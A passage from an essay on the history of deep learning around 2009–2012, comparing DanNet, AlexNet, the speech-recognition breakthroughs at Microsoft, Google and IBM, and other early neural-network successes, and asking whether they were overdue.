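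The organisers' institute, INI, lists the results online, with IDSIA's group of networks at 99.46% correct and a convolutional network by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun at 98.31%. The best method without a neural network, which combined many decision trees, reached 96.14%. IDSIA's networks made about a third as many errors as Sermanet and LeCun's network and a seventh as many as the decision trees. A simple classifier using hand-designed summaries of edge directions, much like the features that ImageNet winners used at the time, scored 95.68%.

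People scored 98.84%, so the network made fewer than half as many mistakes. The organisers divided the test images among 32 volunteers, who saw each sign in its original size, enlarged, and with stronger contrast. They also had one person, the best of eight in a trial, classify all 12,630 images. Stallkamp and colleagues conclude that the convolutional networks outperformed the people they tested, although the human average was higher than the score of LeCun's group. Some images were only 15 pixels wide, and drivers normally see a sign for longer and in context. The result was still remarkable for 2011, but the task used small cropped pictures of objects designed to be easy to tell apart.

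Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-directed the IDSIA work, is the source for the other three wins. His anniversary essay on DanNet, *2011* (Schmidhuber, 2021), lists a Chinese handwriting contest in May 2011 and an early 2012 contest to find nerve cell membranes in microscope images. The last win came on 10 September 2012, a few weeks before the Florence meeting, in a contest to find dividing cells in images of breast tissue. Finding these cells helps predict how a cancer will develop. *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images* (Schmidhuber, 2012) reports that the images measured 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and that the network again learned without pretraining.

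Before AlexNet's result, one group had used much the same method to win contests on handwriting, traffic signs, brain tissue and tumours. Another convolutional network came second in the traffic-sign contest, which suggests that more than one laboratory was using the method.

### How far these tests were from ImageNet

Most of the earlier networks had been applied only to small problems, as is often said, though those problems were not small in every respect.

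| Test | Categories | Training images | Numbers per image | Lowest error by a GPU-trained network before AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 60,000 | 784 | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 11.2% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | about 39,000 | 6,912 | 0.54% |
| Chinese characters | 3,755 | 938,679 | 2,304 | 6.5% |
| Bonn photographs | 12, plus clutter | 40,000 | 196,608 | 16.3% |
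| ImageNet contest | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 150,528 (AlexNet) | none |

Before AlexNet, nobody had trained a convolutional network on GPUs using a dataset that combined large photographs, many categories and a great many examples. The Chinese character dataset had more categories than the ImageNet contest and nearly as many training images, but each image was a small greyscale square with one character in the middle. One pass through ImageNet's training images in AlexNet's format involves about ninety times as many input numbers as one pass through the characters. The Bonn photographs were large enough, but there were few of them and they showed only twelve kinds of object.

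That combination could have failed. Two pictures of the same Chinese character have nearly the same strokes in the same places, while two photographs of a leopard may have almost no matching pixels. Distorting the training images had helped greatly with digits but worked less well elsewhere. On NORB, rotating and stretching the images of toys seemed to make the results worse, and distorting a photograph of one dog can't turn it into another breed. In 2011, someone could reasonably have accepted every IDSIA result and still doubted that the method would work on ImageNet.

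Such a person would have had less reason to doubt the experiment was worth trying. Networks without pretraining had improved at classifying digits, characters and tiny photographs as they were made larger, and the GPUs needed to train them were sold as gaming hardware.

### Why vision researchers were not persuaded

Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher at Berkeley, was among the sceptics. In an introduction to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper in Communications of the ACM, he recalls that vision researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR as "toy datasets". He told Hinton that only results on the real-world datasets the field used would convince them, and he likes to think that this conversation helped to inspire AlexNet.

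Researchers had grounds for this view. The best methods on MNIST differed by only a handful of digits, so researchers could learn almost nothing from a new record about which method was better. Neural networks also had a poor recent history. Malik notes that their few remaining supporters had put much of their effort into learning without labels, with little success on the benchmarks that other researchers cared about. Researchers had a running joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at NIPS, even though the conference was partly about neural networks.

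The demand for results on real-world datasets was fair, but for years it was nearly impossible to meet. The respected datasets before ImageNet were Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC, and Malik says that neither had enough training data for large networks. Deep networks could do well on other datasets, but vision researchers dismissed those. ImageNet was the first widely respected test with enough images. This makes the field's disbelief look less like stubbornness, and it suggests that when the field accepted deep networks depended closely on when enough data became available.

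That explanation is incomplete. The traffic signs were real photographs taken from a moving car, and learned features beat hand-designed ones by a wide margin in a contest run by independent organisers. Vision researchers could perhaps have dismissed this as a narrow industrial task. Some of the resistance also had nothing to do with evidence. Better accuracy would not have satisfied the reviewers who rejected the paper by LeCun's group, because they wanted insight into how to design a vision system, and AlexNet offered no more of that than the rejected paper did.

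Most of the field nevertheless changed its mind after AlexNet, which suggests that doubts about accuracy on realistic images had mattered more than the principle. The field had not completely rejected convolutional networks before then either. CVPR, the leading vision conference, published a version of IDSIA's multi-column paper in the summer of 2012.

Even the ImageNet result left Malik and others with questions. By Malik's account, everyone at the Florence workshop was impressed, but people debated whether the success would extend to finding objects within a scene and whether other groups could repeat it. Some also worried that training might stop at a poor solution, since backpropagation isn't guaranteed to find the best weights. Experiments at other laboratories settled most of these questions within a year or two. Ross Girshick and colleagues, for instance, adapted AlexNet to detect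 objects in PASCAL VOC and got the best results yet. Since researchers had such doubts even after a network won their own contest by ten points, it is not surprising that earlier results on road signs had not persuaded them.

### Did DanNet start the revolution?

Schmidhuber argues in his anniversary essay that no purely convolutional deep network had won an image-recognition contest before DanNet did, that DanNet "triggers deep CNN revolution" in 2011 (a CNN is a convolutional neural network), and that the "similar" AlexNet merely joined later. AlexNet differed mainly in using max(0, x) in its neurons and in using dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Schmidhuber thinks that both helped but neither was really necessary, and that the only important step was to make known methods fast on GPUs.

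Much of this is right. DanNet came before AlexNet, used the same general design and learned by the same method, and the organisers have its traffic-sign win on record. Outsiders also correct the popular story in this way. In a short note, *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, the machine-learning educator Raschka credits Cireşan's group with training such networks a year before AlexNet. He traces the practice back to 2006, but adds that the earlier programs were less flexible.

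The claim about dropout and max(0, x) is harder to accept on this evidence. DanNet used neither, but its results on small images do not establish that an equally good result on ImageNet was possible without them in 2012.

The weakest part of the claim for DanNet is that it triggered the change. If it had, vision researchers should have begun switching to convolutional networks in late 2011 or early 2012. But the teams that finished behind AlexNet in the 2012 contest were still using Fisher vectors, and researchers did not switch en masse until 2013. AlexNet also faced a different kind of test from DanNet, because it competed against vision researchers' best methods on their own benchmark.

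DanNet could still have contributed indirectly by influencing AlexNet. Schmidhuber points out that the Toronto paper cites the IDSIA work, so Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton knew of it by the time they published. The citation does not show how much they took from it, and Krizhevsky wrote his own GPU code.

### Was DanNet premature or overdue?

By Stent's criterion, DanNet was not premature, because vision researchers already knew what convolutional networks were and what they could do. They specifically doubted whether the networks would work on realistic photographs, and anyone with a suitable GPU program could have tested this on ImageNet's public training images. Getting from DanNet to a result the field would accept took few logical steps, though it required substantial resources and success was uncertain. Other specialists could also use such networks, as LeCun's group did in the same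 traffic-sign contest.

One can make a better case that DanNet was slightly overdue. Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times as fast on a GTX 480 as on the GTX 285, the card that both Bonn papers had used in 2009. A group could therefore have obtained most of DanNet's results in 2009 by training two or three times as long. CUDA dates from 2006–2007, so the delay was at most about four years and probably nearer two.

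Even then, DanNet does not meet all of Zuckerman and Lederberg's conditions, one of which is that people would have appreciated the discovery if it had come earlier. Vision researchers gave DanNet little attention in 2011. They would hardly have given it more in 2009, when the ImageNet contest did not yet exist and they had even less reason to take neural networks seriously.

The delay between DanNet and AlexNet is more telling. Schmidhuber dates the first DanNet report to 1 February 2011. By then a GPU program for deep convolutional networks, the GTX 580 and a public set of more than a million labelled photographs all existed, but a network of this kind did not win the ImageNet contest for another twenty months. Part of that time went into work that had not been done for DanNet, such as spreading a much larger network over two cards and keeping it from memorising its training images. A lack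 of hardware or data cannot explain the rest of the delay, which was a matter of months rather than many years.

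## Were the speech-recognition results of 2009–2012 an independent breakthrough?

Deep neural networks overtook the standard method in speech recognition about a year before they did so in image recognition. By the time AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, Microsoft, Google and IBM had all found that deep networks made fewer errors than recognisers their engineers had refined for years. Hinton's students had worked with all three companies, so the companies' results were not fully independent of Toronto's work or of each other. This makes them weaker evidence that deep learning's success was overdetermined than separate discoveries would have been.

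### How speech recognisers worked before 2009

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. It first cuts the recording into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and reduces each frame to a few dozen numbers that describe its sound. At the time, most systems used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of states. Each phone, or basic speech sound, usually has three states, roughly for its beginning, middle and end. From one frame to the next, the model either stays in the same state or moves on, with probabilities learned from recordings. The states are called "hidden" because the recogniser must infer them from the sound.

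To do that, it needs a measure of how well each frame x fits each state s. The usual choice was a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

p(x | s) = c₁N₁(x) + c₂N₂(x) + … + c_K N_K(x)

Each N is a bell curve centred on one typical version of the sound, and the weights c add up to one. A search algorithm combines these values with the probabilities of moving between states and a language model's estimate of how likely each sequence of words is, then picks the best sequence overall.

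*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint article by researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, explains why this method was so hard to beat. With enough bell curves, a mixture can fit any distribution, and researchers had spent decades making mixtures faster and more accurate. The main weakness is that practical mixtures work badly when their inputs are strongly correlated. Neighbouring frames of speech are very similar, so giving a mixture several frames at once helps little.

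A deep network can replace the mixtures and leave the rest of the recogniser almost unchanged. It takes in about eleven neighbouring frames and outputs a probability for every state, p(s | x). The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, p(x | s), which follows from Bayes' rule:

p(x | s) = p(s | x) × p(x) / p(s)

The term p(x) is the same for every state, so the program can ignore it and divide the network's output by p(s), the share of training frames in that state. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 40% and a certain vowel state 10%. If silence makes up 20% of the training frames and the vowel state 0.1%, the results are 2 and 100, so the sound fits the vowel much better.

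The network also needed every training frame to be labelled with its correct state. Engineers got these labels by running a finished mixture-based recogniser over recordings with known transcripts. The new method therefore depended on the old one, and Hinton and colleagues report that a more accurate mixture-based recogniser led to a more accurate network.

### From TIMIT to Bing voice search

In 2009 Li Deng and Dong Yu of Microsoft organised a workshop with Hinton on deep learning for speech. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton presented *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* there, with results on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences that speech researchers used to try out new methods. The task was to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech, rather than words. Their best network had four hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each and a fifth of 128, and they pretrained it before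 using backpropagation. Its phone error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra phones, was 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result in their comparison.

The Toronto group trained on one GPU of an Nvidia Tesla S1070. For the largest networks, each pass through the training set took about five minutes during pretraining and thirteen during backpropagation. Hinton and colleagues estimate that GPUs made training ten to a hundred times as fast, so a thirteen-minute pass would have taken about 2 to 22 hours without one. Training takes many passes, and the group tried many designs.

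Deep networks did not clearly win on TIMIT, because the 2009 comparison left out the strongest conventional recognisers. Hinton and colleagues list one with an error rate of 21.7%, compared with 22.4% for a six-layer pretrained network. An eight-layer network reached 20.7% when given simpler measurements of the energy in each frequency band, which the Gaussian mixtures in conventional recognisers handle poorly. But *Summary and Future Directions* (2016), a first-hand history by Yu and Deng, puts the best mixture-based result on TIMIT at 20.0%.

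Yu and Deng were still interested, because the network had beaten a basic version of the best mixture systems, which earlier neural networks had rarely done. It also made very different errors from Microsoft's own deep model of speech, which scored 24.8%. In early 2010 Yu and Deng began working with the two students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, on voice searches made from mobile phones on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The recordings contained background noise, music, accents and hesitations.

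The team first used the TIMIT design, which got 37.3% of the searches wrong, compared with 36.2% for Microsoft's best conventional recogniser. The breakthrough came when they switched the network's outputs to context-dependent states. A phone sounds different depending on its neighbours, so large conventional recognisers use separate states for different contexts and merge the ones that sound alike. The team used 761 of these merged states as the network's possible outputs.

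In *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) reported that their system recognized 69.6% of searches without mistakes, compared with 63.8% for the best conventional system, with only 24 hours of training speech. Their design combined a deep network from Toronto with a set of states from conventional speech recognition, and the network alone had not been enough.

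Another 24 hours of labelled speech raised accuracy further, to 71.7%, whereas using the same recordings only for pretraining, without their labels, raised it to 69.8%.

### Why Switchboard persuaded the field

The Bing result attracted little attention at first, much like DanNet's contest wins. In *Summary and Future Directions*, Yu and Deng find this understandable because neural networks had failed to beat Gaussian mixture models in the mid-1990s and the new evidence came from a small dataset owned by Microsoft.

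In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft applied the same method to Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations that many groups used as a benchmark. They trained on 309 hours of speech, and the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, fell from 27.4% to 18.5% on the main test. A conventional system needed 2,000 hours of speech, adjustments for each speaker and several rounds of processing to reach 18.6%.

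Hinton and colleagues break this gain into steps, which makes it possible to tell how much of it required a deep network.

| System trained on 309 hours | Parameters | Word error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, eleven frames | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers, eleven frames | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
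| The same, with more accurate state labels | 45.1 million | 18.6% |
| The same, with two-thirds of the weights removed | 15.2 million | 18.5% |

Going from one hidden layer to seven cut the error by 6.1 points without adding parameters, so depth helped far more than any other change. But a network with one hidden layer, the kind researchers had used since around 1990, already beat the mixtures by 1.7 points once it had eleven frames and thousands of context-dependent states. Pretraining reduced the error by less than one point, and by even less in networks with five or more hidden layers.

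This time other groups quickly adopted deep networks, and companies began to put them into their products. The networks were too slow at first. A simple program needed almost four seconds of computing for each second of speech, but within months Google engineers had cut this to about a fifth of a second on an ordinary processor.

As in computer vision, most researchers changed their minds only after a large gain on a benchmark they respected. In speech, that gain came in September 2011, a year before AlexNet.

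### The results at Google and IBM

Google trained its network on 5,870 hours of voice searches and dictation, far more speech than anyone had used for this method. *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) also describes a network trained on 1,400 hours of YouTube recordings. IBM used 50 hours of television and radio news. The four-group article reports these results alongside Microsoft's.

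| Task | Hours of speech | Error with mixtures | Error with a deep network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, main test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switchboard, second test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole searches) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news (IBM) | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

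The researchers were testing a method they had developed or adopted, but they compared it with their own best recognisers, which they had little reason to weaken. On the Google voice task, the mixtures were trained on much more speech than the network. The gains varied, though. IBM's 7% was modest, and only the Switchboard gains came near that of AlexNet, whose 16.4% error was 37% lower than the runner-up's.

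In 2012, Brian Kingsbury and colleagues at IBM improved on this by training a deep network on a measure of errors over whole sequences. Networks normally learned to label each frame correctly, which is only an indirect way to get whole sentences right. Training on whole sequences cut the error on the second Switchboard test from 16.1% to 13.3%, compared with 14.5% for the best mixture-based system with all its adjustments for individual speakers. Kingsbury's team trained the network on a cluster of ordinary processors, so GPUs were very convenient for speech recognition but not strictly necessary.

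### Was the speech breakthrough overdue?

A lack of data cannot explain why deep networks took until 2011 to win on Switchboard. Dan Ellis (1998), a speech researcher then at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, listed Switchboard and Broadcast News among the tasks that had been standard in the field since 1996. Computer vision had no comparable dataset until ImageNet.

Neural networks were not new to the field either. In 1993 Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan published a book on hybrid recognisers, in which a neural network replaced the Gaussian mixtures inside a hidden Markov model. The 2009 systems had the same design, except that the earlier networks normally had one hidden layer. In 1994 Tony Robinson's recurrent network, which feeds some of its outputs back as inputs for the next frame, reached an error rate of 26.1% on TIMIT, only about three points higher than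 the Toronto result fifteen years later.

In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) of the Berkeley group tested the effect of enlarging networks and datasets together. They trained networks with a single large hidden layer on broadcast news. Each network took in nine frames and chose among 54 phonetic categories. Results kept improving as the network and the training data grew together, and Ellis and Morgan were "surprised that such a simple system works as well as it does". For a fixed training time, the best balance was about 25 training frames per parameter.

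The costs appear in Ellis (1998), in *Broadcast News*, a set of slides from that December.

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Hours of speech | Training time | Word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% |

The trend was encouraging, but Ellis and Morgan found that further doubling brought smaller gains for the largest systems, and each doubling made training take two to three times as long. They had made the network wider rather than deeper, which the Switchboard comparison suggests was the less useful direction, though nobody could have known that in 1999.

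Hinton and colleagues explain the long delay by saying that two decades earlier "neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms were adequate" for training deep networks on large amounts of data. That may well be right about the early 1990s, but it leaves open what was possible in 1999 or 2005.

Ellis's training times allow a rough check of the hardware part. The arithmetic needed for one pass through the data grows with the number of weights times the number of frames. Ellis's largest network had about 2.4 million weights and 32 million frames. The Bing network had around 19 million weights but only 8.6 million frames (24 hours of speech at the usual frame spacing), so one pass needed about twice as much arithmetic. The Switchboard network, with 45 million weights and 111 million frames, needed 64 times as much. With the same number of passes, Ellis's computers would have taken about six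 weeks to train the Bing network and nearly four years to train the Switchboard one.

So the Switchboard result could not have been obtained in 1998, but the Bing result could have been, very slowly. Pretraining would have made each run considerably longer than six weeks, and finding a good design takes more than one run. Still, a computer ten times as fast would have cut the six weeks to four or five days, and processors probably improved that much by the mid-2000s.

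The claim about learning algorithms now looks weaker, largely because of the same researchers' later findings. On TIMIT, a six-layer network that started from random weights had an error of 23.4%, only one percentage point worse than with pretraining. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) conclude in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that pretraining is unnecessary when there is plenty of labelled speech and the random starting weights have a suitable scale, which keeps the error slopes in the early layers from becoming tiny or huge. This remedy is simple, but a researcher who didn't know it in 2000 might have tried a deep network, seen it fail and concluded that depth was the problem.

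Pretraining may have mattered mainly because it gave people a reason to try deep networks again. Hinton and colleagues write that its successes revived interest in deep networks, but that in retrospect most of the gain came from using neighbouring frames and context-dependent states. Even the use of context-dependent states was not entirely new in 2010, since Ellis's diagram of the 1998 Berkeley system includes context-dependent recurrent networks. Yu and Deng allow that others may have tried similar ideas earlier but lacked the computing power to make them work.

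Speech recognition also comes closer than computer vision to meeting Zuckerman and Lederberg's condition that people would have appreciated an earlier discovery. The field held yearly evaluations on shared, unseen test data and judged systems mainly by word error rate. Neural networks had never quite disappeared from the field, because many mixture-based recognisers used them to supply extra input features. A large improvement on Switchboard in 2006 would probably have persuaded people much as one did in 2011.

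On this evidence, the speech breakthrough was perhaps five years overdue. The estimate is rough because it depends on one group's training times and on the assumption that someone would have found good settings without the pretraining results to encourage them. But the delay was probably longer than in image recognition, where the contest data had existed for only two years.

### How the method spread from Toronto

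Mohamed brought outside experience of speech recognition to the Toronto team, whose laboratory was known for neural networks. He had worked on speech at a company in Egypt and a university in Belgium before starting a doctorate at Toronto in September 2008, and the TIMIT result came little more than a year later.

The link with Microsoft is the closest. Hinton organised the 2009 workshop with Deng and Yu, and researchers from Toronto and Microsoft analysed the TIMIT network's errors before and after it. Mohamed and Dahl then worked on the Bing project, and Dahl was first author of the resulting paper. Yu was also one of the three researchers who produced the Switchboard result, using the Bing method unchanged.

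Navdeep Jaitly, another Toronto doctoral student, was first author on Google's 2012 paper. Its network design was loosely based on one from the TIMIT experiments. One of Jaitly's co-authors, Patrick Nguyen, had moved from Microsoft Research to Google in 2010, the year of the Bing work, but there is no documented evidence that Nguyen brought the method along.

IBM researchers wrote a joint paper with Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton in 2011, and IBM's pretraining for the broadcast news system followed a procedure similar to Dahl's. But IBM also had experience that did not come from Toronto. Kingsbury took a doctorate at Berkeley in 1998 and, with Morgan, Ellis and others, co-wrote *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, which described their hybrid recogniser for broadcast news. In 2009, before deep networks had much effect on speech recognition, he published the method of training on whole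 sequences that later worked so well on Switchboard. The method cut a hybrid system's word error rate from 34.0% to 27.7%, but few people paid attention because mixture models were still better.

Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, who represent three of the four groups, write that the first deep networks to beat mixture models by a wide margin "all used minor variations of the same successful recipe". That recipe rested on many intuitive guesses, and training was so slow, even on GPUs, that nobody could test which ones mattered. Groups working separately are unlikely to have made the same guesses, so this is good evidence that they copied a method rather than each inventing one.

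At least one other group was working on deep learning for sound at the same time. Lee, Pham and colleagues (2009), in *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks*, found that their network, trained without labels, learned features corresponding to phones. However, they built on the kind of network Hinton and colleagues had introduced in 2006. Their TIMIT task was also easier than recognition, because the system was given the start and end of each phone.

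### One discovery, with three early adopters

The results from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM amount to one discovery. Toronto and Microsoft made it together, and Google and IBM then adopted it. The later results are still valuable as replications because they show that the method worked for different teams, on different kinds of speech, and with amounts of data ranging from 24 to 5,870 hours.

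Kingsbury's work at IBM is the best candidate for a second, independent route. It already combined neural networks, hidden Markov models and training on whole sequences, and mainly lacked depth and the benefit of context-dependent states. Microsoft's own deep models of speech are a weaker candidate because they used a different approach. Either group might have reached the same result within a few years, perhaps in smaller steps, beginning with the modest advantage that a wide network with one hidden layer had on Switchboard. But neither had done so by 2009, and both were in touch with Toronto after that, so we cannot know what they would have done alone.

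Speech and vision also can't be counted as separate successes for deep learning. According to Hsu, Hinton's students began using GPUs for both kinds of task in the late 2000s and succeeded first in speech. AlexNet came from the same laboratory, where researchers had already seen deep networks beat an established method, which must have made a year of work on ImageNet seem more likely to succeed.

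The speech results were, however, independent of the ImageNet contest. Microsoft had its Switchboard result a year before AlexNet won, and the Google and IBM systems didn't rely on AlexNet. The speech systems also worked without convolutional layers, dropout or the max(0, x) function, all of which speech researchers adopted more widely afterwards. If Krizhevsky had never entered the contest, three of the largest technology companies would still have had employees in 2012 who knew how to train deep networks with tens of millions of weights and had seen them outperform older speech-recognition methods.

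## What other deep learning successes came at nearly the same time?

Between 2009 and 2012, neural networks also beat established methods at reading handwriting, finding roads in aerial photographs, removing noise from images and predicting how drug molecules behave. Google trained a network on ImageNet, using ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Two of these projects came from Hinton's laboratory, and most of the others were narrow or brought small gains, so together they are weaker evidence than the list suggests.

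### Google's network on a thousand machines

In December 2011, ten months before the Florence workshop, researchers at Google and Stanford University released the largest neural network yet described. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could learn to detect things such as faces without labels. Their network had a billion weights, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. They trained it on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, which took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

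The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input and so needs no labels. A penalty in the training error kept most of its features inactive for any one image, which pushed each feature to specialise. As in a convolutional network, each neuron took its input from a small window of the image, 18 by 18 pixels in the first layer. But the network had separate weights for every position instead of sharing them across the image, which is partly why it had so many weights.

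After training, the group searched for a neuron that happened to respond to faces. On 37,000 test images, the best neuron told faces from other objects with 81.7% accuracy. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74.0%. When the group removed every training image in which a standard detector found a face, accuracy dropped to 72.5%. Other neurons responded to human bodies and to the faces of cats.

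The ImageNet test is more relevant to AlexNet. Le and colleagues added a layer of classifiers to the network, then trained the whole network further using the labels from two releases of the full ImageNet collection. The scores are the share of images each system labelled correctly.

| ImageNet release | Best earlier result | Google's network, labels only | Google's network, pretrained without labels |
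|---|---|---|---|
| 2009: 9 million images, about 10,000 categories | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| 2011: 14 million images, about 22,000 categories | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

Le and colleagues describe the second result as a relative improvement of 70%, which is correct but flattering, because the error rate fell by only about 7%, from 90.7% to 84.2%. On the 2009 release the gain was only 2.5 percentage points, and without pretraining the network did slightly worse than the best earlier method. A slightly enlarged AlexNet later labelled 32.6% of the images in that release correctly, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The Toronto team had far less computing power than Google, using just two graphics cards, but its network was better designed.

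### DistBelief, an alternative to GPUs

Google trained its network with software called DistBelief. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) presented it as an alternative to GPUs, which typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory. The paper's largest image network had 1.7 billion weights. At four bytes each, the weights alone fill 6.8 gigabytes, whereas AlexNet's 60 million fill about a quarter of a gigabyte.

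DistBelief split each copy of a network across many machines, each handling part of the image and the corresponding weights, and trained several copies at once on different images. The YouTube experiment used five copies, each on 169 machines. Before each step, a copy fetched the current weights from a central set of servers. It then computed the gradients for 100 images and sent them to the servers, which updated the weights.

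The copies did not wait for one another, so one slow or broken machine did not hold up the rest, but each copy usually worked with slightly outdated weights. Dean and colleagues admit that there was "little theoretical grounding" for doing this with deep networks, although it worked well in practice.

With enough machines, the system trained a speech network of 42 million weights to a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time that one GPU needed. But it used those machines inefficiently. Spreading one copy of the network over eight machines made it only 2.2 times as fast as on one, and adding more slowed it down. The largest image network ran about 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one. Three days on 16,000 cores come to more than a million core-hours, which hardly any university group could have afforded.

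Dean and colleagues also report an accuracy of over 15% on 21,000 ImageNet categories. This result and the YouTube paper count as one success, because all eight people who wrote the YouTube paper also worked on this one and the networks had much the same design. Google's researchers also knew of related work elsewhere. Dean and colleagues compare their way of splitting a network between machines to one in a 2009 report by Krizhevsky, and Le and colleagues cite IDSIA's long training times as a reason to build something bigger.

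Still, by the end of 2011 Google had trained a deep network without GPUs on more ImageNet pictures than the contest provided. *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a blog post looking back at the system, notes that it soon became outdated because it didn't support training across several GPUs, although its central servers for weights remained in use.

### Roads and drug molecules in Toronto

Two years before AlexNet, Hinton's laboratory used a consumer GPU to train a network with millions of weights to mark roads in aerial photographs of cities (Mnih and Hinton, 2010, *Learning to Detect Roads in High-Resolution Aerial Images*). The network classified each spot using a much larger surrounding area than earlier systems had used. Mnih and Hinton tested it on about ten times as much data as earlier studies had used, and found that pretraining without labels substantially improved the results.

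The labels came from existing maps, which are plentiful but leave things out and don't always line up with the photographs. In a 2012 follow-up, *Learning to Label Aerial Images from Noisy Data*, Mnih and Hinton changed the measure of error to tolerate both faults, and their best network clearly beat the published results. The European Conference on Computer Vision had accepted the first paper, so not all vision venues were rejecting neural networks in 2010.

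The laboratory's other success came just after AlexNet's, in a 2012 contest that the drug company Merck sponsored on Kaggle, a website for data-analysis competitions. Contestants had to predict how molecules would behave in 15 laboratory tests, including one that measured how strongly they block an HIV enzyme. *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationships*, by Ma, Sheridan and colleagues, reports that each dataset covered between 2,000 and 50,000 molecules. Merck put the first 75% of the molecules it had tested in the training set and the rest in the contest's hidden test set. This split makes prediction harder than a random one would, because chemists move on to new kinds of molecule, but it is closer to how a drug company would use the predictions.

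Merck's usual method was the random forest, which averages many decision trees. It reached an average R² of 0.42, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect. The winning entry reached 0.49. Ma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Merck, had "seldom seen any method in the past 10 years" beat random forests consistently by so much. George Dahl, the Toronto student who had worked on Microsoft's Bing recogniser, led the winning team, which had no chemist or biologist.

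Dahl's follow-up paper, *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (2014), points out that all the contestants received the same training data and the same list of structural features for each molecule. The winner's advantage therefore came from its learning method. AlexNet's main lesson was that networks can replace hand-designed features, but the contest is no evidence of this because it supplied the features. The winning entry combined deep networks with two other methods, though Ma and colleagues consider the networks its most important part and found that networks alone usually beat random forests.

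The Merck and ImageNet wins came from the same laboratory, and both used dropout, a method of randomly switching off neurons. *Dropout*, a talk at the NIPS conference in late 2012, credited the method with records in both recognizing objects and predicting drug activity.

### Handwriting contests without GPUs

The clearest early wins outside Toronto came in 2009, when Alex Graves entered recurrent networks in several handwriting contests at one conference. Graves had developed them with Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA and the Technical University of Munich. The networks scanned an image of a word from all four corners, and their memory cells could carry information from one part of the word to another. A special output layer let them learn from transcriptions that didn't mark where each letter began in the image.

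Graves had already tested the method in 2008 on data from an earlier Arabic contest. *Offline Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that it read 91.4% of the words correctly, compared with 87.2% for the contest's winner, although neither of the method's developers understood Arabic. Beating the winner's score after a contest has ended is easier than winning the contest itself, so the 2009 results are better evidence. Graves's book, *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives them in full.

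| Task in 2009 | Graves's best network | Best rival | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisian town names in Arabic, scanned | 93.4% | 89.4% | first |
| French words, largest dictionary | 91.0% | 83.2% | first |
| Farsi and Arabic letters | 91.9% | 91.3% | first |
| Farsi and Arabic digits | 94.9% | 95.9% | third |
| Tunisian town names in Arabic, recorded pen strokes | 95.7% | 99.0% | second |

None of these networks had more than 600,000 weights, a hundredth of AlexNet's number, so they could be trained on ordinary processors, though slowly. A similar network took over two weeks to learn MNIST's digits. The training sets were also ordinary in size, with about 15,000 to 106,000 examples. The main advance was in the networks' design.

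### Language and image noise

Progress in language was slower. In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) at the electronics company NEC tried to replace hand-designed features with ones learned by neural networks on four standard tasks, such as marking each word's part of speech or finding the names in a text. When trained only on labelled text, the networks did worse than conventional systems on all four. They scored 81.5 out of 100 at finding names, compared with 89.3 for a leading conventional system.

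The networks represented every word by fifty numbers, and most words appeared too rarely in the labelled text for these numbers to become meaningful. In one network, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "persuade" and "blackstock". To improve them, the group trained a network on unlabelled text, first from Wikipedia and then from Reuters news as well, 852 million words in all. For each window x of eleven words, the program made a false version x′ by replacing the middle word with another. If f is the network's score for a window, the error was

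E = max(0, 1 − f(x) + f(x′))

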